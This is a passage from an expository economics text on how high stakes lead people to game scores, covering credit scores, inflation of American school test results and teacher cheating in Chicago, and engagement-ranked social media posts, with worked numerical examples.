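The numbers measure how well a straight line through the scores predicts η. If the traits are normally distributed, Frankel and Kartik note that the loss is also one in the sense of the statistician David Blackwell, which means that no decision that depends on η would go better with the high-stakes score. This need not hold for other distributions. (A normal distribution gives some people a negative γ, which makes no sense as a cost but does describe someone who wants a low score, like a manager about to receive stock options.)

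The numbers also depend on the assumption that the observer and the people being judged settle on the linear equilibrium. In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2019) constructed nonlinear equilibria for the same kind of model. If gaming ability varies enough, the observer would prefer one of these to the linear equilibrium. Ball calls them unrealistic, and linear rules have the advantage that an observer can find them by running regressions.

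### When easier gaming helps the observer

Making gaming easier for everyone can muddle the score further, but it does not always do so. Suppose the stakes are 4 and someone publishes a free guide to raising the score. If the guide doubles everyone's gaming ability, informativeness about η falls from 0.50 to 0.34, just as it would if the stakes rose to 8.

However, the guide may narrow the gap in gaming ability if people who already know the tricks learn nothing from it. If it halves the standard deviation of gaming ability, informativeness rises from 0.50 to 0.68. Average gaming also rises, but the observer can subtract the average.

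### A lender and an employer read the same score

Frankel and Kartik use their result to identify an *externality*, a harm that a decision imposes on someone who has no part in it. Showing a score to a new observer gives people more reason to raise it, so the observers who already used it can learn less from it.

Suppose at first only a lender uses a credit score. Borrowers gain 2 for each unit rise in the lender's estimate of them, so the score explains 0.68 of the variance in their natural actions. Then an employer starts using the score too, and borrowers gain another 2 for each unit rise in the employer's estimate. The lender and the employer see the same score and want to know the same trait, so they form the same estimate. The stakes rise to 4, and the score now explains only 0.50 of the variance for both.

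The lender now cannot explain 0.50 of the variance, up from 0.32, although its own loans are no more attractive than before. The employer, which previously knew nothing, now has an informativeness of 0.50 and no reason to take the lender's loss of 0.18 into account. Borrowers also spend more on gaming. Someone with a gaming ability of 1 now spends 1 instead of 0.47.

If accuracy is worth the same to both, the employer gains more here than the lender loses. But the lender can lose more than the employer gains when a job matters much more to people than a loan. If the employer adds stakes of 18 instead of 2, both end up with an informativeness of 0.20, and the total of 0.40 is less than the 0.68 that the lender had alone. The gain and the loss are equal when the added stakes are about 6.2.

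Feller and Schäfer also found that a new audience can make a report less useful to investors, but their result required managers to differ in how much they wanted to impress that audience. Frankel and Kartik's result holds even if everyone wants the job equally, as long as some people can raise their scores more easily than others.

### Who reads credit records

As in the example, real credit records have several kinds of readers. In the United States, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion hold credit files on about nine in ten adults, according to *Consumer Credit Reporting Data* (Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2024). These files are the main source of information for millions of lending decisions. Insurers also use credit reports to set premiums, landlords to choose tenants, and employers to decide whom to hire, according to *"Maximum Possible Accuracy" in Credit Reports* (Hynes, 2017).

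However, American employers usually see a version of the credit report without the score. Settling an overdue debt may impress both a lender and an employer, but moving a balance from one card to another may raise a borrower's score without making her report look better to an employer. The externality applies only to the parts of the record that matter to both lenders and employers. Insurers fit the example better, because many of them calculate premiums with scores based on the same files.

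The Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Credit Reporting, Credit Bureaus, Credit Scoring, and Related Policy Issues* (2020) discusses the use of credit information in hiring and elsewhere outside finance in terms of possible harm to consumers. Frankel and Kartik's argument suggests that these uses could also harm lenders, but it has had little influence so far. Gibbs and colleagues find that the American debate about credit bureaus has focused on privacy, fairness and data quality, with theoretical work on manipulation playing a smaller part.

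### How borrowers raise their scores

A credit score depends partly on the *utilisation rate*, the share of available credit that a borrower is using. Ball points out that a borrower can lower this rate by spreading spending over several cards, without becoming any less likely to default.

Suppose she owes $3,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit, a utilisation rate of 60%. If she opens another card with the same limit, the rate falls to 30%, although she owes the same amount. Kovrijnykh, Livshits and Zetlin-Jones (2024), in *Building Credit Histories*, found that existing lenders typically raise a borrower's limit after she opens additional cards, especially if she is new to borrowing. If her first lender raised her limit to $7,000, her utilisation rate would fall further, to 25%.

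But a new card may reflect the borrower's quality as well as her knowledge of how scores work. Kovrijnykh and colleagues think that lenders treat credit from a competitor as good news about the borrower, because the competitor has presumably looked at her application and decided that she is a reasonable risk.

Ball quotes Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, who said in 2017 that scoring models "may not be telling us the same thing that they have historically" because people were working so hard on their scores. His opinion is informed, but it does not distinguish a general rise in scores from unequal gaming.

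The same distinction matters for the evidence from the American mortgage crisis. Xudong An and colleagues reported in 2012 that a model fitted to mortgages from 2003 underpredicted defaults on subprime mortgages from 2006 by up to 40%. But Geetesh Bhardwaj and Rajdeep Sengupta found that borrowers with higher scores still defaulted less often. A forecast that is too optimistic about everyone means that lenders subtracted too little for gaming. Showing that scores had become muddled would require evidence that they had become worse at distinguishing good borrowers from bad ones. Borrowers in those years also overstated their incomes and hid second mortgages, so credit scores were not the only information that had changed.

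Benjamin Keys and colleagues found something closer to muddling in 2010. Lenders treated a credit score of 620 as the minimum for mortgages they could easily resell, so a few points mattered far more there than elsewhere. Among borrowers who provided little documentation, those just above 620 defaulted more often than those just below it. Keys and colleagues attribute this to lenders checking applicants less carefully when they expected to sell the loan, though borrowers who raised their scores to reach 620 could also have caused it. The pattern appeared only in loans with little documentation, where a lender's own checks matter most. This favours their explanation, since borrowers with full documentation also had reason to raise their scores to 620.

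Researchers also struggle to measure how informative a credit score is, because a lender sees whether its customers repay but never learns whether the people it rejected would have done so. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) combines lenders' data with credit records to estimate the default risk of applicants who were only just rejected. A full test of Frankel and Kartik's result would need such estimates before and after a change in the stakes.

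Errors in the records make the externality smaller. Hynes cites an estimate by the US Federal Trade Commission that 21% of credit reports contain material errors. Suppose random errors add a variance of 1 to the score in the example. The score then explains 0.45 of the variance in natural actions when only the lender uses it, and 0.39 when the employer uses it too. The lender loses 0.07, compared with 0.18 without the errors, because a score with errors is less informative to begin with and less worth gaming.

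### Borrowers who respond by repaying

Borrowers in Frankel and Kartik's model can raise their scores only by gaming, whereas real borrowers can also raise them by paying their bills on time, which takes effort but makes them better customers.

Credit bureaus partly exist for this reason. The early American ones mainly helped shops avoid bad customers, according to Gibbs and colleagues, who draw on a history by Josh Lauer. By the late 1920s, some shops also found that customers repaid faster after the shops advertised their bureau membership. This fits the economic argument that borrowers take more care when a missed payment will damage their reputation with every other lender, though it is not a controlled comparison.

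When employers check credit records, borrowers have another reason to repay. Lenders may then learn less from credit scores but still lose less money. Some American states restrict these checks, and the restrictions could show which effect is stronger. After a ban, scores should predict default better if borrowers had mainly been gaming them, and defaults should rise if borrowers had mainly been repaying more. Both could happen, in which case lenders would have better information about a riskier group of customers.

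Jorge Padilla and Marco Pagano argued in 2000 that credit bureaus discipline borrowers best when they share only bad news, such as missed payments, even though a fuller record would be more informative. If bureaus also shared good news, a borrower with years of good payments would have less to fear from missing one.

### Observers who value gaming ability

The result can also reverse if the observer values gaming ability. An employer might want someone who is naturally careful with money and also good at mastering complicated rules. Suppose the employer is the only observer and cares equally about the two traits, so that quality is η + γ. The traits are still independent, each with a variance of 1.

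When nothing depends on the score, the employer learns η exactly but nothing about γ, so the score explains half of the variance in quality. At stakes of 2, the slope is 1 and each person adds γ points, so her score is η + γ and informativeness is 1. If the stakes rise further, people with high gaming ability add too much, and the score overstates their quality relative to everyone else's. At stakes of 20, informativeness falls to 0.77. An observer with mixed interests can therefore want some gaming, but not an unlimited amount.

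### Scores that combine several features

A real credit score combines many features of a borrower's record. Ball extends the setting to multiple features by giving each person a separate natural level and gaming ability for each one. How much a person games a feature depends on her ability to change it and on the weight the observer gives it.

Suppose a lender sees a borrower's utilisation rate, rescaled so that higher is better, and the length of her credit history. Both measure her quality, which has a variance of 1. Borrowers can game the utilisation rate, and their ability to do so also has a variance of 1. Nobody can game history length, but it contains random error with a variance of 1. When the stakes rise from 2 to 4, the lender reduces the weight on utilisation from 0.59 to 0.42 and raises the weight on history from 0.21 to 0.29. Informativeness falls from 0.79 to 0.71, less than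 half as much as it fell when the lender had only one score.

Ball also considers a company, such as the credit-scoring firm FICO, that combines the features and shows lenders only the total. The company can make lending decisions more accurate by giving some features less weight than a regression would, which discourages gaming, and giving others more weight to keep the score right on average. Other things being equal, it should cut the weight most on features that some people can game much more easily than others. Lenders would want to reverse the cut if they could see each feature, but they see only the total.

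## School tests before and after they carried consequences

School test scores, unlike credit scores, can be checked against a second measure on which nothing depends. In the 1990s several American states began to reward and punish schools for their results on a state test, while samples of students in the same states also took a national test that had no consequences for anyone. If students had really become better readers, scores on both tests should have risen.

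### A second test as an audit

The national test is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). It covers each subject broadly, and each student in the sample answers only part of a large pool of questions. Trained administrators run it instead of the students' teachers. No student or school receives a score, so schools have little reason to prepare for it.

Researchers call a test with this purpose an *audit test*. We can write a student's state score as x = η + g, where η is now her knowledge of the subject and g is what gaming adds. Her audit score is y = η + e, where e is luck and averages zero. Because the two tests use different scales, researchers divide each test's gain by the standard deviation of students' scores on that test. If the average state score rises by 0.4 standard deviations and the average audit score rises by 0.1, the difference of 0.3 is *score inflation*.

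Students may not try hard on a test that doesn't count, but this lowers their audit scores every year and so has little effect on gains. Differences in content are a bigger problem. If a state has its schools teach more fractions and tests students on them, students may learn something real that NAEP hardly measures. The testing expert Robert Linn warned that a gap between state and NAEP trends does not prove that NAEP is right, although it raises doubts about how far the state's gains extend beyond its own test.

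NAEP also lacks results for individual schools, so it can measure average inflation in a state but not how much inflation differed from school to school. Average inflation misleads anyone who tracks a state's progress over time, but only differences in inflation can distort a ranking, as in the example of the five test-takers.

### Kentucky and Texas

Kentucky introduced its KIRIS test in 1992 and promised money to teachers at schools that improved enough. White (1997) reported in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* that by 1997 scores were rising in every subject at elementary, middle and high schools.

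In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared KIRIS with other tests to see how much of the gains on KIRIS were real. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores on KIRIS rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, while Kentucky's NAEP reading scores did not rise. In mathematics, the gains from 1992 to 1996 were about four times as large on KIRIS as on NAEP. A report to the state legislature then recommended a change that would have delayed the teachers' money by at least two years. According to Education Week (1998), the report's authors would be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" without the change.

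The gains in Texas were so large that people called them the "Texas miracle". Students had to pass the state's test, the TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the results affected how the state judged schools and sometimes what teachers earned. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared fourth-graders in 1994 and 1998. Reading scores on the TAAS rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of colour, about as much as in the rest of the country.

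In fourth-grade mathematics, by contrast, Texas's NAEP scores rose by between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations from 1992 to 1996, clearly more than the national average, so students there had learned more mathematics. The TAAS gains were still much larger, although they covered 1994 to 1998. In eighth-grade mathematics, Texas improved only slightly more than the country on NAEP but made very large gains on the TAAS.

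A team led by David Grissmer at the same research organisation, RAND, had recently praised Texas's NAEP results after comparing states and allowing for their students' family backgrounds. Klein and colleagues published their paper two weeks before a presidential election in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* described the two papers as seemingly contradictory, but the teams had asked different questions. Texas students could do well for their backgrounds while the TAAS exaggerated how fast they were improving.

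A result from older students looks more dramatic but is harder to interpret. Haney reports in *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education* that the share of students who passed all the TAAS graduation tests rose by 20% between 1994 and 1997, while the share who passed all parts of a Texas college-readiness test fell from 65.2% to 43.3%. Only some students who take the graduation tests later take the college test, so a change in who took it could explain some of the fall.

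Jacob's *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different tests, so Texas and Kentucky were not unusual. Jacob also compared individual questions on the TAAS and NAEP. Differences in the skills tested and the question formats could explain why fourth-graders gained more on the TAAS than on the NAEP, but not why eighth-graders did. Some of the fourth-grade gap may therefore reflect real but narrow learning.

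### Drilling and choosing students

Some ways of raising test scores teach students much more than others. In *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) sorted types of test preparation by how they were likely to affect what score gains mean. Students learn more from extra teaching time and better lessons, but altering their answers only raises their scores. Shifting lesson time to tested topics or practising particular kinds of question can increase learning or only raise scores.

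Texas made narrow practice easy by publishing the TAAS questions after each test and using much the same format, wording and diagrams the next year. Teachers reported spending much of their class time on preparation, and some schools hired outside contractors. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) reports that schools elsewhere also took time from subjects that their states did not test.

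Schools could also concentrate on the students whose scores mattered most. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, a federal law, judged schools by the share of students who reached a "proficient" score. If 10 of a school's 100 students are three points short, and teachers raise only those students' scores by three points each, the pass rate rises by 10 percentage points but the average score by just 0.3 points. Neal and Schanzenbach, in *Left Behind by Design*, argue that such rules give schools little reason to help students who are far below the proficient score or safely above it. In their Chicago data, gains were concentrated near that score, but Ho and Polikoff cite other studies that did not find this pattern.

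Schools can also keep weak students out of the results. Brian Jacob found signs of this in a 2005 study of Chicago, which raised the stakes of its tests in 1996. The city put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its students reached the national norm in reading, and students in certain grades needed minimum scores to move up. Mathematics and reading scores on the city's test then rose sharply compared with earlier trends and with other large Midwestern cities. Younger students made no such gains on a low-stakes state test.

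Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggested that the gains came from skills specific to the city's test and from greater student effort. Teachers also placed more students in special education, held more students back a year and spent less time on science and social studies. Greater effort on test day is a borderline case of gaming, because it makes a score a better measure of what a student knows, but officials can mistake it for learning when they compare the new scores with old ones.

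### Teachers who changed the answers

Jacob and Levitt also used Chicago data in *Rotten Apples* (2003), a well-known estimate of cheating by teachers and school administrators. They examined every answer that students in grades 3 to 7 gave on the city's multiple-choice test over several years, more than 700,000 student records in all.

Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of cheating. The first was a jump in a classroom's scores one year followed by unusually small gains, or a decline, the next, because students cannot carry over knowledge they never had. The second was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as identical responses to a block of consecutive questions, or a class that got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. In ordinary classrooms the two signs were only weakly related. Among classrooms with the most suspicious answers, however, large jumps and falls in scores were far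 more common than that weak relationship would predict. Jacob and Levitt used the excess as their estimate of cheating.

Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating occurred in 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms on at least one of four tests each year, depending on where they drew the line for "suspicious". For any single test, the figure was 1.1% to 2.1%. These are probably underestimates. When Jacob and Levitt altered real answer sheets, correcting six answers for half of a class, their method caught fewer than 60% of the cases. When they shuffled students into imaginary classrooms, it found no cheating.

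In 2002 the city let them check their method by retesting more than 100 classrooms under supervision, a few weeks after the official test. The table shows average gains since the previous spring, in points on the test's scale.

| Classrooms | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Mathematics, official test | Mathematics, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
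| Smaller gains, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

The classrooms with large gains and normal answers kept most or all of those gains on the retest, so ordinary bad luck cannot explain why the classrooms suspected of cheating lost so much. In randomly chosen classrooms, the average gain fell only from 14.5 to 12.2.

The same figures show why average inflation and differences in inflation need separate treatment. If 2% of classrooms cheat on the reading test and each gains 16 points, cheating adds only 0.3 points to the city's average gain of 14.3, which someone following the city's progress would barely notice. But on the official reading test, the suspected cheaters outscored the classrooms that had apparently earned their gains, while on the retest the suspected cheaters gained much less. Bonuses for gains on the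 official test would therefore have gone to the wrong teachers.

Cheating also rose with the stakes. In classrooms whose earlier scores were one standard deviation below average, the two policies that the city began to introduce in 1996 raised the rate of cheating on a given test by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points, a combined increase about equal to the overall cheating rate of 1.1%. Classrooms with average or better scores showed no increase. Teachers were about 50% more likely to cheat when they gave the test to their own students, which suggests that opportunity mattered as well as motive.

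### How unevenly schools inflated

Cheats were a small minority in Chicago, and measuring how much other kinds of gaming vary requires an audit test for each school. Klein and colleagues gave their own audit tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders at 20 Texas schools a few weeks after the TAAS.

The table shows correlations for individual students and for school averages. A correlation of 1 would mean that two tests ranked all the students or schools in the same order, and a correlation of 0 would mean that their scores had no linear relationship.

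| Pair of measures | Students | School averages |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mathematics and independent science | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| TAAS mathematics and independent mathematics | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| TAAS mathematics and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Correlations between the TAAS and the independent tests fell almost to zero when researchers compared school averages, although they should have risen because averages are usually more reliable than individual scores. A school's average on TAAS mathematics was almost unrelated to its average on another mathematics test, but it predicted the school's TAAS reading average very well. This would make sense if some schools prepared intensively for the TAAS in both subjects and others did not.

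The TAAS could still be useful for comparing students because only about 8% of the variance in its mathematics scores was between schools. Suppose true knowledge is split the same way, and score inflation is unrelated to knowledge, equal within each school, and as variable between schools as their true averages. Informativeness would then fall to 0.50 for schools but only to 0.93 for individual students. A teacher's comparisons of students in her own class would not be affected.

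However, inflation unrelated to quality could never reduce the correlation between schools to zero. The correlation reaches zero only if inflation rises by a full point for every point by which a school's true average is lower. The relationship between scores and poverty suggests that something like this happened. On the independent mathematics test, schools with more students in the subsidised lunch programme had much lower averages, with a correlation of −0.72. On TAAS mathematics the correlation was 0.13, and the schools with the most poor students did better than those in the middle. The poorest schools therefore seem to have inflated their scores most, which fits other researchers' finding that teachers at low-scoring Texas schools spent more time on test preparation.

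The sample was small and came from one part of Texas, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from it. In a sample of 20, chance could reduce a true correlation of 0.4 to near zero, but it is very unlikely to do the same to a correlation of 0.78. Some students also reached the top of the TAAS scale, which would hide differences among good schools, but only 9% answered at least 95% of the mathematics questions correctly.

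Statewide results show a similar pattern. In 1998 the gap between white and black fourth-graders in Texas was one standard deviation in NAEP reading, slightly wider than in 1994. On the TAAS it was about half as large and had been shrinking. The TAAS score ceiling may explain part of this difference too, because it holds down the highest scores.

### Real gains, and what scores predict

The stakes also made some students learn more. Ho and Polikoff report that two studies of No Child Left Behind found gains in elementary mathematics of around a quarter of a standard deviation on NAEP, a test schools had little reason to game. The evidence for gains in reading was weaker. A 2011 National Research Council report, however, found small overall effects on low-stakes tests and practically none for several programmes. Ho and Polikoff attribute the difference partly to newer studies and partly to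 what counts as small, since they consider even 0.2 standard deviations worthwhile.

Some of the best evidence of lasting benefits comes from Texas itself. David Deming and colleagues found in 2016 that when high schools in the 1990s risked a "Low Performing" label, their students did better on the state test, were more likely to finish college and earned more at age 25. Higher-rated schools responded partly by gaming the system, moving weak students into categories exempt from the test, and their students did worse in later life.

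If gaming had badly damaged the scores, they should also predict college results poorly. Koretz, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Freshman Grade Point Average From College Admissions Test Scores*, compared state high-school tests with admissions tests, using data from the City University of New York and public colleges in Kentucky. When combined with high-school grades, either test predicted first-year college grades about equally well, and using both barely improved the prediction. This held in both systems, although the high-school tests carried different stakes for students.

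PACE (2019), a research centre on Californian education, likewise found that the state's Smarter Balanced test predicted first-year university grades and whether students returned for a second year as well as the SAT admissions test did. The SAT mattered far more to a student's own prospects, so if high stakes destroyed most of a score's information, we would expect the state test to predict these outcomes much better.

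These findings are evidence against a large loss of information about individual students. They are weaker evidence about the ranking of schools, because forecasts for students can stay accurate even when score inflation makes comparisons between schools unreliable, as in the example where informativeness fell only to 0.93. Admissions tests can also be gamed, so if they and the school tests predict equally well, both could have lost information. Mbekeani and Koretz, in *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools*, suggest that students of all races from some New York high schools may do worse in college than their admissions scores predict. Unequal inflation could explain this, but so could weaker teaching or money troubles at college.

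The evidence that higher stakes inflated average scores is strong. The evidence that they made scores less informative is thinner and mostly concerns schools. The Chicago evidence comes closest to testing Frankel and Kartik's result on higher stakes, because cheating there increased in weak classrooms but not in others when the stakes rose, which widened the differences in gaming. The 20 Texas schools show what badly muddled rankings could look like, but nobody had tested those schools the same way before the stakes rose.

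### Lower stakes since 2015

The Every Student Succeeds Act replaced No Child Left Behind in 2015. According to Ho and Polikoff, it substantially reduced the number of schools likely to feel serious pressure. Almost all states now also judge schools by how much their students improve. This accounts for differences in what students knew when they arrived but does not prevent gaming, as the large gains of Chicago's suspected cheaters show.

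States can also inflate their results more simply, by lowering the passing score. In 2024, when national NAEP reading scores were below their 2019 level, Oklahoma and Wisconsin lowered the scores students needed to count as proficient, so more students passed with the same knowledge. Anyone comparing pass rates over time could mistake this for progress. But the change was public and applied to every school in the state, so it did far less harm to comparisons between schools than secret or unequal gaming would. The federal government regularly maps each state's standard onto the NAEP scale, which helps readers correct for such differences.

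If higher stakes made school rankings less accurate, the rankings should have become more accurate as pressure weakened after 2015. Researchers would need audit scores for individual schools from before and after the change to test this, but NAEP does not provide those scores.

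## Online posts ranked by engagement: when gaming skill goes with quality

The best social media posts may contain the most gaming, unlike in Texas, where the weakest schools seem to have inflated their scores most. Platforms rank posts partly by *engagement*, which counts things like clicks, replies and minutes watched. Creators can raise engagement with better content or with tricks such as sensational headlines, so it reflects both quality and gaming.

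### Why tricks and quality can rise together

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, modelled creators who compete for a user's attention. A post has a quality q and an amount of tricks g. It costs q + cg to make, where c is below 1, so tricks are cheaper than quality. If the user reads the post, it gets an engagement of q + g. The user's enjoyment is

α + q − g/t

where α is the enjoyment from a post that nobody put any effort into, and t is the user's tolerance for tricks. The user won't read a post with an enjoyment below zero. Of the posts that the user would read, the platform shows the most engaging one, and its creator earns 1.

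Suppose α is 0 and t is 1. The user then reads a post only if it has at least as much quality as tricks. Creators would like to add only tricks, but they must match each unit of tricks with a unit of quality to keep the user reading. Every post therefore has equal amounts of both, and its engagement is twice its quality. Ranking these posts by engagement gives the same order as ranking them by quality, even though half of the engagement comes from tricks.

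If two creators compete, neither can settle on one level of quality, because the other would do slightly better and win. In equilibrium, each picks a quality at random, with every level between 0 and 1/(1 + c) equally likely. A post at the top of that range costs 1, the most its creator could earn.

| Cost of a unit of tricks (c) | Highest quality | Average quality of the post shown |
|---|---|---|
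| 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

When tricks take more effort, users see lower-quality posts, because creators still need tricks to win and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for any number of creators, as long as users are equally tolerant and α is not too low. They conclude that platforms may improve quality by publishing their ranking rules, as Twitter did in 2023, because creators would then waste less effort working out how to game them.

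This result holds only when tricks take less effort than quality. If c rose above 1 in the example, creators would stop using tricks, and average quality would return to 0.67, the same as if the platform ranked posts by quality alone. Higher quality also doesn't make users better off here. The user's enjoyment is zero in every row of the table because the tricks cancel out the quality. If α were 1 and tricks took no effort, users would still get zero, whereas a platform that recommended posts at random would give them 1, since creators would have no reason to add tricks.

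When users differ in tolerance, engagement no longer ranks posts by quality. A user with a tolerance of 3 will read a post with a quality of 1 and 3 units of tricks. A user with a tolerance of 1 would ignore that post but read one with a quality of 2 and 2 units of tricks. Both posts have an engagement of 4, although the second is twice as good. Creators may also each target one kind of user, and a creator who can win only a small part of the audience invests little. Immorlica and colleagues show that with ten sufficiently different kinds of user and free tricks, average quality can be 0.1 or lower, compared with 0.67 under ranking by quality. With enough kinds of user, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement.

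The model also assumes that users can judge a post's quality and tricks before they read it, but clickbait often works because they can't. If users could judge these only after reading, and stayed on the platform anyway, creators could add tricks without adding quality.

### Angry tweets with more favourites

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted correlation in survey data that Smitha Milli and colleagues had collected from 1,730 Twitter users. Each participant answered questions about the top ten tweets in two feeds, one ranked by engagement and one in chronological order. Immorlica and colleagues measured quality by a tweet's number of favourites, and tricks by the participant's rating, from 0 to 4, of how angry its author seemed. The table shows rank correlations between the two measures.

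| | All tweets | Political | Non-political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement-ranked feed | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Chronological feed | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

All of the correlations except the last are statistically significant, but they are small. Even for the largest, anger accounts for only about 2% of the variation in how tweets rank by favourites. In the engagement-ranked feed, the correlation for all tweets is higher than for either group alone, which suggests that it arises partly because political tweets are both angrier and more popular. Immorlica and colleagues think the correlations may be weak because participants rated anger by different standards.

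A more serious problem is that favourites are themselves a form of engagement. If anger itself attracts favourites, angrier tweets will get more of them even when they are no better than others. Immorlica and colleagues also found that favourites correlate positively with many other emotions, including pleasant ones that their model would not count as tricks, so emotional tweets may simply get more favourites.

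How a feed selects posts can also distort the correlation. A weak post gets into an engagement-ranked feed only if it has plenty of tricks, while a very good one can get in without any, so quality and tricks will look less positively related in the feed than they are among all posts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) makes a similar point, that researchers cannot infer the correlation between quality and engagement from the posts users see in a ranked feed. The chronological feed doesn't select posts by engagement, but the correlation for non-political tweets there is practically zero. The Twitter data are therefore compatible with the model but give it little support.

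The same work reports that most platforms already give substantial weight to measures of quality, and that its participants generally believed using many of these measures keeps users for longer. This fits the model's prediction that users get little enjoyment from a feed ranked purely by engagement.

A later simulation, *CHASE* (2026), followed content optimised for ranking over 20 rounds in six domains, including books, retail and the web. In all six, the features that helped a document rank highly became less closely related to independently judged quality. This alignment fell by between 0.018 (books) and 0.107 (the web) but stayed positive throughout. Average quality barely changed in several domains and rose in retail, so a ranking can become less informative even when the content isn't getting worse. The simulation compared quality only with ranking, so it does not test whether quality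 and the use of tricks rise together.

Other models predict the opposite correlation. In *Performance Manipulation* (2026), workers who use AI compete on a measure of output that they can raise with their own expertise or with easy, routine work. Only workers of low ability manipulate the measure, although strong enough competition can force even the most able to add some routine work to keep their rank. Whether the correlation is positive or negative depends on who gains most from gaming the measure and who can most easily get away with it.

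### What the correlation does to a score

To see how much the sign matters, suppose that natural actions η and gaming ability γ both have a variance of 1, and write ρ for the correlation between them. The score is

x = η + kγ

where k is the number of points that people add per unit of gaming ability. The slope and informativeness are then

β = (1 + kρ) / (1 + k² + 2kρ)

R² = (1 + kρ)² / (1 + k² + 2kρ)

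The two are equal when ρ is 0, as in most of the examples so far, but differ otherwise, as the case of k = 1 shows.

| Correlation (ρ) | Variance of scores | Slope (β) | Informativeness (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 1 |

The last row matches the example in which every post had equal amounts of quality and tricks. Engagement was twice the quality, so a reader could recover quality exactly by halving engagement. In the first row a reader also has to halve differences in scores, but there the reason is that people with high natural actions tend to be worse at gaming, so on average only half of a difference in natural actions shows up in the scores.

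Informativeness equals the slope multiplied by 1 + kρ, where 1 + kρ is how much the score rises on average when the natural action rises by one unit. An observer who knows only the slope can't tell how informative the score is. Knowing the stakes as well doesn't help, because all four rows are equilibria at stakes of 2 if people game according to g = sβγ.

The slope can be above 1. If ρ is −0.8 and the stakes are 0.375, people add half a point per unit of gaming ability, the slope is 1.33 and informativeness is 0.80. Gaming pushes scores closer together in this case, so the observer has to magnify the differences between them to estimate the natural actions.

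A positive correlation also limits how much information is lost when stakes are high. As k grows, the score becomes almost a pure measure of gaming ability, but gaming ability is also evidence about natural actions. Informativeness therefore falls towards ρ², which is 0.25 when ρ is 0.5, rather than towards zero, as it does when the traits are independent. For example, if richer students both know more and get more coaching, scores on even a heavily coached test will still provide some information about what students know.

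### When a high score is a bad sign

If people who are good at gaming tend to have low quality and gaming is heavy enough, the slope becomes negative. With ρ at −0.8 and k fixed at 2, the slope is −0.33, so the observer should expect lower quality from people with higher scores.

This happened with the donors Fay, Gus and Hal when the payment was 2 and the least generous of them gave the most. It could last because the clinic paid donors regardless of what onlookers thought of them. But when people game only to impress the observer, they stop once a high score counts against them.

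If ρ is negative, no equilibrium can have a negative slope. In such an equilibrium, the observer would hold high scores against people, so people would try to lower their scores, and the best gamers would lower theirs most. Since the best gamers are mostly people of low quality, low scores would then be a sign of low quality, and the observer would have to treat high scores as a sign of high quality. Frankel and Kartik show that there is always at least one equilibrium with a positive slope.

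The observer may have trouble finding the equilibrium, however. Suppose ρ is −0.8, the stakes are 2, and the observer starts with a slope of 1. Rerunning the regression each time people respond gives slopes of −0.33, 0.61, 0.04 and 1.07, and then a negative slope again. An observer that kept recalibrating this way would alternate between trusting and distrusting high scores. At the equilibrium slope of 0.5, informativeness is only 0.10, so a high score is very weak evidence of high quality.

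### Advertisers who want gaming ability

Someone who uses a score may value the gaming ability that muddles it. An employer who valued natural action and gaming ability equally learned most at moderate stakes, as in the earlier example about careful borrowers. An advertiser looking for creators who can draw a crowd might care much more about gaming ability than about natural action, and much higher stakes can help such observers.

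Suppose the two traits are independent and the advertiser gives gaming ability, γ, four times as much weight as η, so it wants to know 0.2η + 0.8γ. If nothing depends on engagement, creators don't game it, and engagement explains only 0.06 of the variance in what the advertiser wants to know. Informativeness rises to 0.74 at stakes of 2. At stakes of 20, creators add four points per unit of gaming ability, so the score is η + 4γ. This is exactly five times what the advertiser wants to know, so informativeness is 1. As stakes rise further, informativeness falls only slightly, approaching 0.94.

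When η and γ are positively correlated, the interests of different observers conflict less. With independent traits, a score's informativeness about η and its informativeness about γ add up to 1, so making the score more informative for one observer makes it less informative for the other. If ρ is 0.5 and k is 1, the score explains 0.75 of the variance in each trait.

### Prices and ranks

Platforms often respond to tricks by giving them less weight in the score. Gans and Kominers found that this can increase gaming if the score sets a price, such as a creator's fee, but not if it allocates a fixed number of places, such as the top slots in a feed.

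A simplified version shows the mechanism. Let a post's score be

x = η + λ(v + a)

where v is how sensational a creator's style naturally is, a is the sensationalism she adds to gain attention, and λ is the weight of sensationalism in the score. Natural quality η and natural style v are independent, each with a variance of 1. Adding a units costs a²/2. Everyone adds the same amount, so readers can subtract it, but they cannot separate η from v. The slope, or trust in the score, is 1/(1 + λ²).

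If advertisers pay creators their estimated quality, one more unit of sensationalism raises the score by λ and the payment by βλ. Creators therefore add

a = βλ = λ / (1 + λ²)

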